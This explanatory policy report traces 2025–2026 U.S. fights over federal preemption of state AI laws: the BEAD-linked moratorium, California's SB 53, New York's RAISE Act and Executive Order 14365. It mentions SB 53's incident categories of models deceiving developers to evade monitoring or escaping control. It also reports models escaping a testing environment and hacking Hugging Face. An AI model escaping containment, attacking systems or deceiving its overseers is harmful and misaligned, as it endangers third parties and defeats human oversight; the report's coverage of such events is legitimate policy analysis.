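Cruz chose the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which extends internet service to places that lack it. Congress had authorized $42.45 billion for it, according to the U.S. Code. Roll Call (2025) reported that the text Cruz's committee released on June 5 would add $500 million to the program for AI infrastructure and require states to pause their AI rules to be eligible.

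The draft drew two objections almost at once. The Center for American Progress argued that its wording still banned enforcement in every state, whether or not the state took the money, despite what the committee's summary implied. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) pointed out that the draft would let the Commerce Department take back BEAD money it had already awarded.

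On June 25 Cruz released a revision that called the ban a "temporary pause". The Senate Commerce Committee's one-page summary, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, said that the conditions applied "if - and only if" a state chose to take some of the new $500 million, and that the pause was "voluntary and not a federal mandate on states". Cantwell replied that all $42.45 billion was at risk.

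Their disagreement depended on how BEAD money is distributed. The Commerce Department first commits ("obligates") money to a state, which then commits it to the companies that lay the cables. By June the first step was complete, but according to Cantwell no state had begun the second. She read the revised text as freezing the second step until a state certified that it had paused its AI laws. Commerce would also have gained the power to withdraw ("deobligate") a state's earlier award and attach the new conditions when it reissued the money. This put $317 million at risk for Utah, even if the state never applied for money from the new fund.

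Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, partly agreed with each senator. They agreed with Cruz that the pause itself bound only states that accepted new money. But the deobligation clause covered all "grant funds", regardless of when Commerce had awarded them, so a state that took part of the $500 million and then broke the pause, even by accident, could lose its entire BEAD award. They also thought that a state that declined the new money might become bound by the pause if Commerce withdrew its old award for another reason, such as poor performance, and then reissued it with the AI condition attached.

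The last version of the text, the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, seems to rule out that second possibility. It required certification only from states that had received some of the new money, and applied the condition on future awards only to the new $500 million. It did not fix the first problem. So under this version, Cruz was right that a state could avoid the ban by declining the new money, and Cantwell was right that a state that accepted it would be risking its old grant.

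Accepting the money would have been a bad gamble for the states. Once Commerce had set aside $25 million to negotiate bulk contracts, an even split among the 50 states would have given each about $9.5 million. Utah would have been risking $317 million to get its share. Any state that cared about its AI laws had good reason to refuse, and if many had refused, the ban would have achieved little. Commerce Secretary Lutnick nevertheless wrote that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI". The Center for American Progress took this as a sign that he did not regard the pause as optional. A truly voluntary program of this size probably could not have produced a single standard.

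The arrangement was also open to challenge under the constitutional limits on grant conditions. A state that had taken a few million dollars for AI could have argued that it was never clearly told this would put its whole broadband award at stake. It could also have argued that a pause on AI rules, though obviously related to money for AI infrastructure, has very little to do with money for rural internet service. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics welcomed a ten-year pause but warned in *Commerce Committee Should Be Wary of Tying State AI-Law Moratorium to BEAD* (2025) that tying two unrelated policies together could undermine innovation in both.

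Bullock and Arnold thought that AI companies, as well as Commerce, could probably have enforced the pause by suing to stop a participating state from applying its AI laws, because it was written as a plain prohibition, much like the airline statute, under which courts have let airlines sue. They considered this a second Byrd rule problem, since a right for outside companies is not a condition of a grant to a state. Congress could have fixed the problem by making the loss of the new money the only penalty, but the final text did not do so.

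### Supporters and opponents

Bloomberg Government called the pause the top priority of major technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. Trump's technology advisers Michael Kratsios and venture capitalist David Sacks also backed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, Cruz's staff collected endorsements from the US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers, the Consumer Technology Association, the American Innovators Network, which represents startups, and conservative groups such as Americans for Prosperity and the Club for Growth.

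Most of them argued that a patchwork of state rules would be expensive to follow, especially for small companies. Several added that a pause would give Congress time to write national rules. The National Retail Federation said there was "much to learn from the states already regulating AI" but wanted those states' existing laws paused along with any future ones. Neither the House nor the Senate text required Congress to write national rules during the pause. Scott Wiener, the California state senator whose bill on advanced AI models Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, told his followers that Congress was "incapable of meaningful AI regulation to protect the public".

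The opposition was wider and less partisan. Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the moratorium, according to a statement by Cantwell published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). PBS reported that a majority of Republican governors, led by Trump's former press secretary, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, signed a letter to Congress against it. Parents whose children had died as a result of online harms also appealed to senators. One of them, Megan Garcia of Florida, called the moratorium "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". House members including April McClain Delaney wrote to Senate leaders about the broadband condition in a letter published by her office. News From The States reported that state lawmakers also liked the ban less the longer they looked at it.

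Tying the ban to broadband funding probably made it harder for Cruz to win Republican support. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans valued their own states' AI rules, and that some objected to putting popular internet grants at risk. In Cruz's home state of Texas, Governor Greg Abbott had just signed a sweeping AI law, which The Texas Tribune (2025) judged would likely jeopardize the state's share of the new money. The newspaper counted four Republican senators among the ban's fiercest critics: Rand Paul of Kentucky, Josh Hawley of Missouri, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee.

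### The five-year compromise

By the last weekend of June, the provision had passed procedural review. The parliamentarian had accepted the June 25 text, then reportedly advised a rewrite, then approved the provision again. "The issue is settled," Cruz said. But he still needed votes, and he tried to win over Blackburn.

Blackburn wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and performers' rights, including Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024. That act forbids using any technology to copy an artist's voice without permission, though, as the Institute for Law and AI notes, legislators plainly passed it because of AI. On June 29 the two senators had a new text that differed considerably from the House's.

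| | House text, May 22 | Blackburn–Cruz text, June 29 |
|---|---|---|
| States covered | All | Those that took any of the new $500 million |
| Length | Ten years | Five years |
| Provisions with a criminal penalty | Exempt | No separate exemption |
| Generally applicable laws | Had to treat comparable non-AI systems alike | Had to put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI |
| Examples of such laws | None | Deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights to a person's name, voice and likeness |

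The compromise also fixed the problem with "and" in the House text by letting a general law qualify without having to promote AI. But the phrase "undue or disproportionate burden" created a new problem. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, argued that the phrase applied to every law on the list of examples, because a comma separates it from the list's last item. If so, the ELVIS Act was at risk, because AI companies bear nearly all of its burden, which looks disproportionate almost by definition. The laws that Blackburn had bargained for would probably not have been protected.

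R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* took a calmer view, arguing that the new text only named a few kinds of general law that the moratorium already exempted. That fairly describes the drafters' intent, but a company sued under the ELVIS Act would have had good reason to argue for the stricter reading, and the wording gave that argument reasonable support. A coalition of more than 130 children's safety and consumer groups told senators that states would now have to prove that their laws were not too burdensome. Cantwell's side circulated the coalition's statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. The amendment did not assign the burden of proof to anyone, so that question would also have had to be litigated.

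The deal lasted about a day. Blackburn withdrew from it on the evening of Monday, June 30, and told MeriTalk that the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She then filed an amendment to delete the provision with Cantwell, the Maine Republican Susan Collins and the Massachusetts Democrat Ed Markey, as Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) reported.

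### The 99 to 1 vote

The Senate voted on Blackburn's amendment early on July 1, during an all-night session on amendments to the bill. The Congressional Record (2025) lists it as vote 363, on amendment 2814 "to strike the section relating to support for artificial intelligence". The amendment passed 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting no.

The lopsided tally makes the opposition look larger than it was. Cruz certainly still believed in the provision, but The Washington Times (2025) reported that he voted to delete it. With Republicans holding 53 seats and Democrats presumably united, four Republican defections were enough to remove the ban. Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Johnson had already come out against it. Collins was a sponsor of the amendment, and the Congressional Record shows that Lisa Murkowski of Alaska signed on as well. Those six Republicans and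 the 47 Democrats and allied independents made 53 senators, and others may have opposed the ban quietly. But once the provision was lost, supporters had nothing to gain by voting to keep it, and doing so would have put them on record as siding with technology companies against bereaved parents and Republican governors. StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement* described the ban as having "lost virtually all support before a vote".

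The 99 senators did not vote against preemption as such. Blackburn's stated objection was that Congress should not block the states until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and online privacy. That left room for a bill that replaced state laws with federal rules. Such a bill would not be easy to pass, though. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that disagreement over preemption had already doomed recent attempts at a federal privacy law.

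The Senate passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, and Trump signed it on July 4. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said of the moratorium, "We're still gonna work it," Inside Privacy reported. Later that year, Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill.

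## State laws on frontier models and the defense bill, September to December 2025

When the Senate deleted the moratorium in July 2025, several states were already considering laws on frontier models. The Carnegie Endowment described bills in California, New York and Michigan, and the Michigan bill had a Republican sponsor. California and New York enacted theirs before the end of the year. Over the same months, Republican leaders in Congress tried again to override state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill.

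### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls it the first law of its kind in the nation. Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

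Legislators also narrowed SB 53 in response to opponents. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will send the legislature recommended changes each year.

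AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's final text. The law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. The developer must have used, or intend to use, that much computing itself, so a startup that lightly adapts another company's model seems to be outside the law. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

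SB 53 deals only with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human supervision. Deepfakes and children's safety, which had dominated the fight over the moratorium, are mostly left to other laws.

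A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of models it uses only internally. It must review the framework every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

Under the law, each company writes its own rules but then has to follow them, and the state can sue if it doesn't. The law does not set a maximum level of risk or prescribe a test, so a company can be fined for breaking a demanding promise but not for making a vague one. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, defends the general approach, arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules and that the state should let companies design their own safeguards, make them disclose the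 evidence, and have government bodies check it. Without the audits that legislators removed, though, the original law gave the state fairly few ways to check.

Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model. Large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. None of these rules requires developers to get the state's permission before releasing a model.

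Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
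- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can be reportable before anyone has come to harm, and that turned out to matter within a year.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions bar developers from silencing or punishing a covered employee who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a violation of the law or a substantial danger from catastrophic risk. If the employee proves that the report contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses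 it.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. "Illusion" is a bit strong, because other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower statute, including the right to report violations of SB 53. That still leaves a gap for an engineer outside the safety team who sees a danger that breaks no law.

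Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply only to large developers and run up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest of these developers, that maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue per violation. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents but face no civil penalty under the act if they don't.

Two less-noticed provisions of California's law bear on the preemption debate. One overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The other lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's incident reporting, provided the federal version is roughly as strict or stricter. California had therefore already accepted that one rule is easier to follow than several, and was prepared to defer in part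 to a federal one.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature had passed a tougher bill in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also barred developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, which the National Law Review explains as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. California's SB 53 has no such ban, so a developer there can disclose a grave risk and still release the model if its own framework allows that.

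Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection was fair as applied to the ban, since nobody had established what a reasonable level of catastrophic risk from an AI model would be. Her proposed amendments were a complete rewrite, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and talks appeared to stall before legislative leaders won back some of what she had cut.

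Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025. "The federal government doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI," she wrote on X. She signed the legislature's text along with an agreement to replace most of it in the new year. She signed the replacement on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The December text was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, on about March 19, eight days before Hochul signed the amendments. The amendments, printed in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, moved the effective date to January 1, 2027.

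The amended act copies most of SB 53's definitions almost word for word, but it is stricter in several ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. They must describe their safety practices "in detail". A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. Large developers must pay a share of the office's costs and file a statement with it every two years identifying their main owners. A company that does not file can be fined $1,000 a day.

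However, New York dropped not only the ban but also, according to MultiState, the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. California's law therefore gives safety researchers at AI companies better protection, while New York's regulator will hear about incidents sooner and has more power to act on what it learns.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as signed, December 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 |
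|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Over 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | None; cost of computing used instead | $500 million |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | No | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
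| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | Higher than in the amended act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | Ninetieth day after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

The amended act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. MultiState suggests that this limit may help the state in court, presumably against a claim that it regulates business conducted wholly elsewhere. The limit excludes very little, because any widely used chatbot operates in New York.

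### SB 53's first year

By December 2026, only SB 53 had been in force long enough to judge, and its record was mixed. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November under the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

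Yet *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state had said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Under the law's definitions, loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a cyberattack only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which has a $1 billion threshold for property damage. The deception category might have fitted better, but it requires a model to deceive its own developer in a way that demonstrates greater catastrophic risk. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the original, stricter bill.

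OpenAI also came to want a stronger law. It had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to require monitoring for serious incidents while models are still in training or testing, as well as tighter cybersecurity (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). One executive Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed pointed out that smaller competitors might struggle to afford this. That is a good reason to question OpenAI's motives, but the gap in the law is still real. Ziosi and colleagues also want California to make sure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

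In 2026 California adopted laws on independent audits of AI, one of the ideas it had dropped earlier. The governor's office described the laws as the country's first standards for independent AI audits and assessments, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

It is harder to find out how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to send the legislature its first anonymized summary until January 2027. New York's first summary is due a year later.

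SB 53 has more clearly succeeded as a model for other states. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes this quickly. Because the New York law closely follows California's, a developer can probably use much of the same paperwork for both. This weakens the complaint about a patchwork of state laws on frontier models, though it has little bearing on state laws on hiring software or chatbots.

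### The defense bill

In the fall of 2025, the White House and Republican leaders were looking for another bill to which they could attach preemption. Trump called in November for "one Federal Standard", and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to put preemption into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. Congress reliably passes this bill, so members often try to attach measures that would struggle to pass on their own.

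Unlike the budget bill, the defense bill was not subject to the Byrd rule, so Scalise could have covered every state directly. But without reconciliation, the bill could not pass the Senate by simple majority, and he needed at least seven votes from the Democratic caucus as well as the Republicans. Cruz had failed to hold the Republicans in June, when he needed only their votes.

Supporters of preemption could now cite SB 53 as a reason to act quickly. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, argued that legislators in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York were trying "to impose their will on the rest of the country". They were partly right about frontier models. SB 53 applies to a company's frontier models wherever people use them, and anyone in the country can read a framework published for California, so California had in effect set a national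 disclosure rule. Whether this burdens or benefits the other 49 states depends on one's view of the rule.

The White House also put pressure on Congress with a draft executive order that leaked in November. According to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws*, the draft gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an "AI Litigation Task Force" to challenge state AI laws, and it proposed conditions on federal grants. The draft implied that Trump would act alone if Congress did not. This was a weak threat because, as Axios observed, an order would have far less force than a statute. Members of Congress who disliked preemption had good reason to prefer lawsuits that the states might win over a statute that preempted state laws.

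Opponents organized quickly, helped by their experience that summer. Thirty-six state attorneys general wrote to Congress against preemption. So did more than 290 state lawmakers and separate groups of faith leaders, whistleblowers and unions, according to MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*. MacKenzie's organization, Americans for Responsible Innovation, was campaigning against the measure.

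Republicans also remained divided over the ban. Cruz still supported it, but Axios reported that prominent figures in Trump's movement opposed it, as did state lawmakers, attorneys general and members of Congress. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida called it "a subsidy to Big Tech", according to StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill*.

In the first week of December, Scalise conceded that the defense bill wasn't the "best place" for preemption and said Republicans would look for another place. The House Armed Services Committee released the bill's final text on December 7 without preemption, MeriTalk reported.

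This defeat was less decisive than the one in July. Neither chamber held a recorded vote on the provision, and congressional leaders sometimes drop a controversial measure simply to protect the bill around it. But both attempts had the same weakness: they would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws without replacing those laws with a federal standard. Trump had asked for such a standard, but Axios described the December version his allies offered Congress as overriding most state AI laws "without any additional federal regulatory framework".

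That made it easy to build a coalition against both. Parents worried about chatbots, musicians worried about voice cloning and researchers worried about catastrophic risk all stood to lose state protections and gain nothing. The loss would have been especially clear for frontier models. A ban enacted in December could have blocked SB 53 only weeks before it came into force. Because the federal reporting rule proposed under Biden had never taken effect, that would have left developers with only voluntary commitments.

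Supporters of a ban wanted to block state laws before writing a federal standard because companies would otherwise have to build their compliance systems around those laws while Congress wrote one. But Congress had now twice refused to block the state laws first. Offering a standard alongside the ban would have given members who wanted some regulation a reason to vote yes. It might still have failed, since the parties would have had to agree on how strict to make the standard and whether states could go further.

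On the morning after the defense bill came out, Trump promised a "ONE RULE" executive order within the week, writing that a company could not be expected to get "50 Approvals every time they want to do something". Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a developer to get a state's approval before releasing a model. Trump signed the order on December 11, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act.

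## The December 2025 executive order and its legal basis

In the opening section of Executive Order 14365, Trump made three complaints about state AI laws. He said that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for startups, that some states make companies build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate beyond their own borders. The only law he singled out was the Colorado AI Act, which he said "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

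The order's stated policy is to sustain American dominance in AI through "a minimally burdensome national policy framework". Most of the order deals with state laws that conflict with this policy. But a state law can conflict with a president's policy and still be lawful, so each tool in the order needs legal authority from a source other than the policy itself.

The draft that leaked in November had also attacked SB 53. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, noted that the final version no longer mentioned SB 53 or dismissed catastrophic risk as a "purely speculative suspicion". Bullock still thought the administration would probably target SB 53, but no longer considered this virtually certain.

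| Section | Who must act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney general | Set up the AI Litigation Task Force | January 10, 2026 |
| 4 | Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 |
| 5(a) | Commerce Department | Announce conditions on leftover BEAD money | March 11, 2026 |
| 5(b) | All agencies | Review their discretionary grants | None |
| 6 | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Open a proceeding on a federal reporting standard | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list |
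| 7 | Federal Trade Commission | Issue a policy statement on "truthful outputs" | March 11, 2026 |
| 8 | Two White House advisers | Draft a bill for Congress | None |

The Washington Legal Foundation reported in June 2026 that Commerce and the FTC had missed their March deadlines and that the delay at Commerce had also held up the FCC.

### The task force and the list of state laws

The AI Litigation Task Force's only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. Trump suggested challenging them on the grounds that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, are preempted by existing federal regulations, or are "otherwise unlawful in ...".

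Trump clearly had the power to create this unit, and the Justice Department has sued states before, including Arizona in 2010 over its immigration law. There is also a case for having federal lawyers watch state legislatures. An essay in the administrative law blog Notice & Comment warns that states can use their shared authority over commerce to expand their own power, and that Congress has little capacity to notice and correct this.

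In the Arizona case, however, the department could cite federal immigration statutes. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* objects that Trump's order identifies no statute that state AI laws violate. It also argues that the department must base its enforcement actions on acts of Congress. That requirement may be too strict, since the Constitution binds the states too. But the objection is a serious problem for any claim that federal regulations preempt state AI laws, because the administration had spent much of 2025 withdrawing federal AI rules. Bullock adds that a company facing heavy costs under a preempted state law could have sued without the government's help, and he knew of no such suit against the most prominent laws by December 2025. The department's remaining grounds for challenging most state AI laws are the Commerce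 Clause and the First Amendment.

Commerce's list was supposed to help the task force choose its targets. At a minimum, it had to include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. Commerce could also name state laws it favored. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) expected the list to cover bias testing, impact assessments and transparency requirements.

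A federal department needs little legal authority to publish a list of state laws it considers "onerous", because the list binds nobody. The list becomes a legal problem only when federal grants depend on it. The order does not define "onerous" or give states a hearing, so a state could lose a grant simply because federal officials disliked its law.

### Broadband money and other grants

In June 2025, Commerce restructured the BEAD program and withdrew its approval for spending on anything other than building networks. Bullock cites an estimate that this "non-deployment" money would come to more than $21 billion, about half the program. Trump told Commerce to make states with listed laws ineligible for this money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

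The final version of Cruz's proposal had applied only to states that accepted part of a new $500 million. Trump's condition applied to any state with a listed law, and the sum at stake was about 40 times as large. The main legal difficulty is that Congress had not voted for Trump's condition. Congress gave Commerce a formula for dividing the BEAD money among the states, and nothing in the statute appears to let the department withhold money over policies that have little to do with broadband.

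Trump anticipated this objection and told Commerce to explain in its notice how a patchwork of state AI laws threatens broadband construction and the growth of AI applications that need fast connections. The claim about applications is more plausible, because if state laws held back AI services, fewer people might pay for fast internet and new networks might be less worth building. But Bullock finds the connection hard to take seriously, since a law requiring an AI developer to publish a safety framework does not stop anyone from laying cable.

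A recent case helps the states. After Trump ordered agencies to keep federal funds from "sanctuary" jurisdictions, the Transportation Department required its grant recipients to cooperate with immigration enforcement. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island held those conditions unlawful because the department had exceeded its authority under the grant statutes, acted arbitrarily, and violated the constitutional limits on spending conditions.

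The government's best defense of the BEAD condition is procedural. The BEAD statute exempts Commerce's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that lets courts overturn arbitrary agency actions. In suits brought under the BEAD statute, a court can overturn a decision essentially only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States would reply that a suit accusing Commerce of exceeding the statute does not arise "under" it. Courts sometimes accept that argument, but only in a narrow set of cases. Bullock says "no one knows for sure" whether the administration could legally withhold the money.

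The states seem to have the better case on the merits, mainly because Congress did not authorize the condition. Coercion would be harder to prove, since a one-time broadband grant is a much smaller part of a state's budget than Medicaid. Even a state that won its lawsuit could go without the money for years, which might deter legislators from regulating AI. Some states would face more pressure than others. Bullock quotes Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who pointed out during the moratorium fight that small conservative states with large rural populations need BEAD funds, while California and New York "can afford to take a pass".

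Section 5(b) covers far more money but is much vaguer. Every agency had to consider whether it could attach AI conditions to its discretionary grants. To meet those conditions, a state would have to avoid passing a conflicting AI law or, if it already had one, sign a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period. The federal government gives state and local governments about $1 trillion a year in grants, and more than a quarter of that is discretionary.

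Some grant statutes leave an agency almost free to choose who gets the money, and a condition about AI policy might well be related to a grant for AI research. For most grants, states could make the same objections as with BEAD, and the Administrative Procedure Act would usually support them. Sehgal (2026) concluded in *POTUS Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation to Vermont legislators, that agencies' authority would vary from program to program. The condition also covers any law that the task force has "challenged", so the Justice Department could put a state's grants at risk by filing a lawsuit, before any judge had ruled.

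### Does the Communications Act reach AI?

The order required the FCC, which regulates telephone, broadcast and cable companies, to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are the obvious targets. This is the closest the order comes to real preemption, because a valid FCC rule would displace state law. Such a rule could also have replaced the state requirements with a federal one, which neither of the bans that failed in Congress would have done.

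This depends on whether Congress gave the FCC any power over AI. The commission had never claimed significant authority over AI development, though its chairman, Brendan Carr, said in 2025 that it was "taking a look". One possible basis is section 253 of the Communications Act, which lets the FCC preempt state rules that keep companies from providing telecommunications services. Telephone companies use AI to run their networks, so the FCC might be able to preempt a state law that made this impractical. That would justify a narrow ruling about networks, but it would offer little support for a disclosure standard for chatbot developers.

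The basic objection is that AI is not a telecommunications service. People reach AI models over the internet, but they also reach their banks that way, and the FCC does not regulate banking. Courts have also become more skeptical of agencies that claim new powers under old statutes. Judges generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law until the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. The Court also expects clear authorization from Congress before an agency settles a question of great economic and political importance.

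Even some supporters of preemption think the FCC would lose. Bullock quotes Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter, who called the attempt to derive preemption from the Communications Act "a Quixotic exercise in futility". Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, essentially agrees. The Biden administration could cite the Defense Production Act for its proposed reporting rule, but Bullock knows of no comparable authority for the FCC.

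### The FTC and "truthful outputs"

Trump told the FTC chairman to issue a policy statement explaining when the FTC Act's ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to an AI model's truthful outputs. A policy statement generally can't preempt anything. It announces how an agency reads a statute, which a judge may or may not find persuasive. To escape a state law, a company would have to convince a judge that the law conflicts with the FTC Act itself.

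To see the argument for such a conflict, suppose a bank uses a model that accurately predicts which borrowers will default but gives one ethnic group lower scores on average. If a state made the developer raise that group's scores, the scores would no longer be the model's best estimate, and a bank that believed they were would be misled. The state would then be requiring something that federal law forbids.

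Bullock, who thinks the Colorado AI Act is a bad law, replies that it did not require this. The act told companies to take "reasonable care" against algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, so it could have forced a change to an accurate score only where another valid law already did. Under FTC precedents, a practice is deceptive only if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. A developer who tells the bank that it has adjusted the scores has not deceived the bank, so the developer could obey both laws. Many outputs, such as a recommendation about whom to interview for a job, are not statements of fact and cannot be true or false.

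As far as Bullock could tell, the FTC had never used the ban on deception to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law. ZwillGen also points out that the theory reverses earlier FTC guidance, which had treated algorithmic bias as a legal risk for companies. The theory is weak, but it could still succeed if nobody contests it. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had signed the act but strongly criticized it and supported federal preemption to get rid of it. Bullock was not sure who would have standing to defend the law if the state's attorney general chose not to.

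### The legislative recommendation

Section 8 assigned two White House advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, to draft a federal framework for AI that would preempt conflicting state laws. This raises no legal difficulty, because the Constitution expressly lets a president recommend bills to Congress. The framework would have no legal effect unless Congress passed it, which Bullock considered unlikely.

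Under Trump's order, the legislative recommendation could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, AI computing and data center infrastructure (apart from generally applicable permitting reforms), or a state's own purchase and use of AI. The order left room for further exceptions.

The leaked draft did not include the child safety exception. The exception applies only to the legislative recommendation, although ZwillGen described child safety laws as exempt from the federal preemption efforts. The task force could still sue over a state law on children and chatbots, and an agency could withhold a grant because of one. Some conservative commentators thought officials would leave such laws alone anyway. Bullock was less sure, because "child safety" is a loose category and states could rewrite many of the laws the White House most dislikes as child safety laws.

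### SB 53 and the Commerce Clause

SB 53 is a good test of the Commerce Clause theory because the leaked draft attacked it by name and no clause limits it to models developed or used in California.

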